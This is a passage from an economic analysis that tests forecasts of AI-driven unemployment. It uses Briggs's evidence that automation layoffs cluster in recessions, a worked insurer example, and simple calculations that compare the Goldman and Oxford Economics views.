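Goldman's most important claim is Briggs's finding that companies tend to automate work and cut labour costs when the economy slows, so automation eliminates few jobs in good years and many in bad ones.

Suppose our insurer has 100 claims clerks and buys software that could do the work of 30. While business is good, the managers put off dismissing the 30 clerks, because it would mean severance payments, unhappy colleagues and a risk that the software fails. The political writer Richard Hanania has suggested other reasons a manager might keep people whose work AI can do, such as having somebody to share the blame when things go wrong. Then a recession comes, premiums fall, and the insurer has to save money. It dismisses the 30 clerks because the software can do their work, and it doesn't hire them back when business recovers.

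Briggs' main evidence is the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. It stayed roughly level while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't return to its earlier level afterwards. He also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years. If unemployment rises by three points, an occupation with 100,000 workers would lose about this many more jobs than it would have in a stable economy:

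100,000 × 4% × 3 = 12,000

The effect was smaller in comparisons between industries. When overall unemployment was already rising, productivity gains from new technology raised it by another 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of recessions, and each had other causes of lasting job losses. Factories were moving production abroad in the early 2000s, so a machine operator's job lost in 2001 may have gone to another country rather than to a machine. The pandemic changed where people worked and shopped. The list of sharp drops also doesn't include the 1990–91 recession. AI may follow a different pattern, since companies can subscribe to software in a boom without buying expensive machinery, and many of the jobs most exposed to it aren't routine.

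If Briggs is right, a recession would have a much larger effect than the even spread of job losses calculated above. Suppose half of Goldman's 9% lost their jobs within two years. At 38 weeks each, that would add:

(4.5% ÷ 2) × (38 ÷ 52) = 1.6 percentage points

This would add to the unemployment a recession usually causes, and people would probably take longer than 38 weeks to find work. In September 2025, Oxford Economics expected the US economy to slow but avoid a recession (*US 2026 outlook*, 2025). Its forecast of gradual change may therefore depend on the economy continuing to grow.

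Goldman's theory also allows weak demand and AI to cause the same layoffs, whereas the Oxford Economics brief treated them as competing explanations. In the insurer's case, the recession brought the clerks' layoffs forward, and the software meant they were not rehired. A company in that position could honestly credit AI, but a company with no useful software could make the same claim to avoid talking about its sales. AI-washing would be most tempting, and hardest to detect, when real replacement was most common.

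### What the first eleven months can tell us

Oxford Economics had warned that the outlook could change quickly if AI developed rapidly and a wide range of firms adopted it fast. AI did develop rapidly in 2026, and adoption was quick too. But three-quarters of US employers still weren't using AI in November, and many of the rest used it lightly. The forecast therefore hasn't been tested under the conditions Oxford Economics thought most dangerous.

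The low unemployment rate also looks slightly better than it should. The labour force shrank by one million people over the year to November, Rainey reports, which can lower the rate without anybody finding work. In a labour force of about 170 million, 4.0% unemployment means 6.8 million people. If all of the missing million had kept looking and found nothing, the rate would have been:

(6.8 + 1.0) ÷ (170 + 1) = 4.6%

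That is an upper limit, since many of them will have retired or left the country. Even 4.6% is far below the rates Amodei warned of. If unemployment had been rising steadily from 4% in May 2025 towards 10% in May 2030, it would have reached 5.8% by November 2026. The year's figures are decent evidence against such a steady climb, but they don't rule out a later surge, because three and a half of his five years remain.

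The year is much weaker evidence against Goldman, which also expects few AI layoffs while the economy is growing. Suppose the Oxford Economics view implied a 95% chance of low unemployment in a year like 2026, and Goldman's view a 90% chance. Someone who began the year thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give Oxford Economics a probability of:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

The evidence so far should hardly have changed a reader's mind about the forecast, and next year's may not help much either. Goldman expects the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 without a recession, and the job market to stay as it is for one more year before AI displacement begins to matter more.

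A recession would be a better test, but the useful evidence would come in the recovery, because unemployment rises in every recession. If the insurer goes back to 100 clerks when its business returns, the layoffs were cyclical. If it stays at 70 and national unemployment still falls back to 4%, the other 30 would have found different work, so Briggs would be right about the clerks and Oxford Economics right about the economy. The forecast of gradual change would fail only if the clerks' jobs didn't come back and enough people like them remained unemployed to keep national unemployment from falling back.
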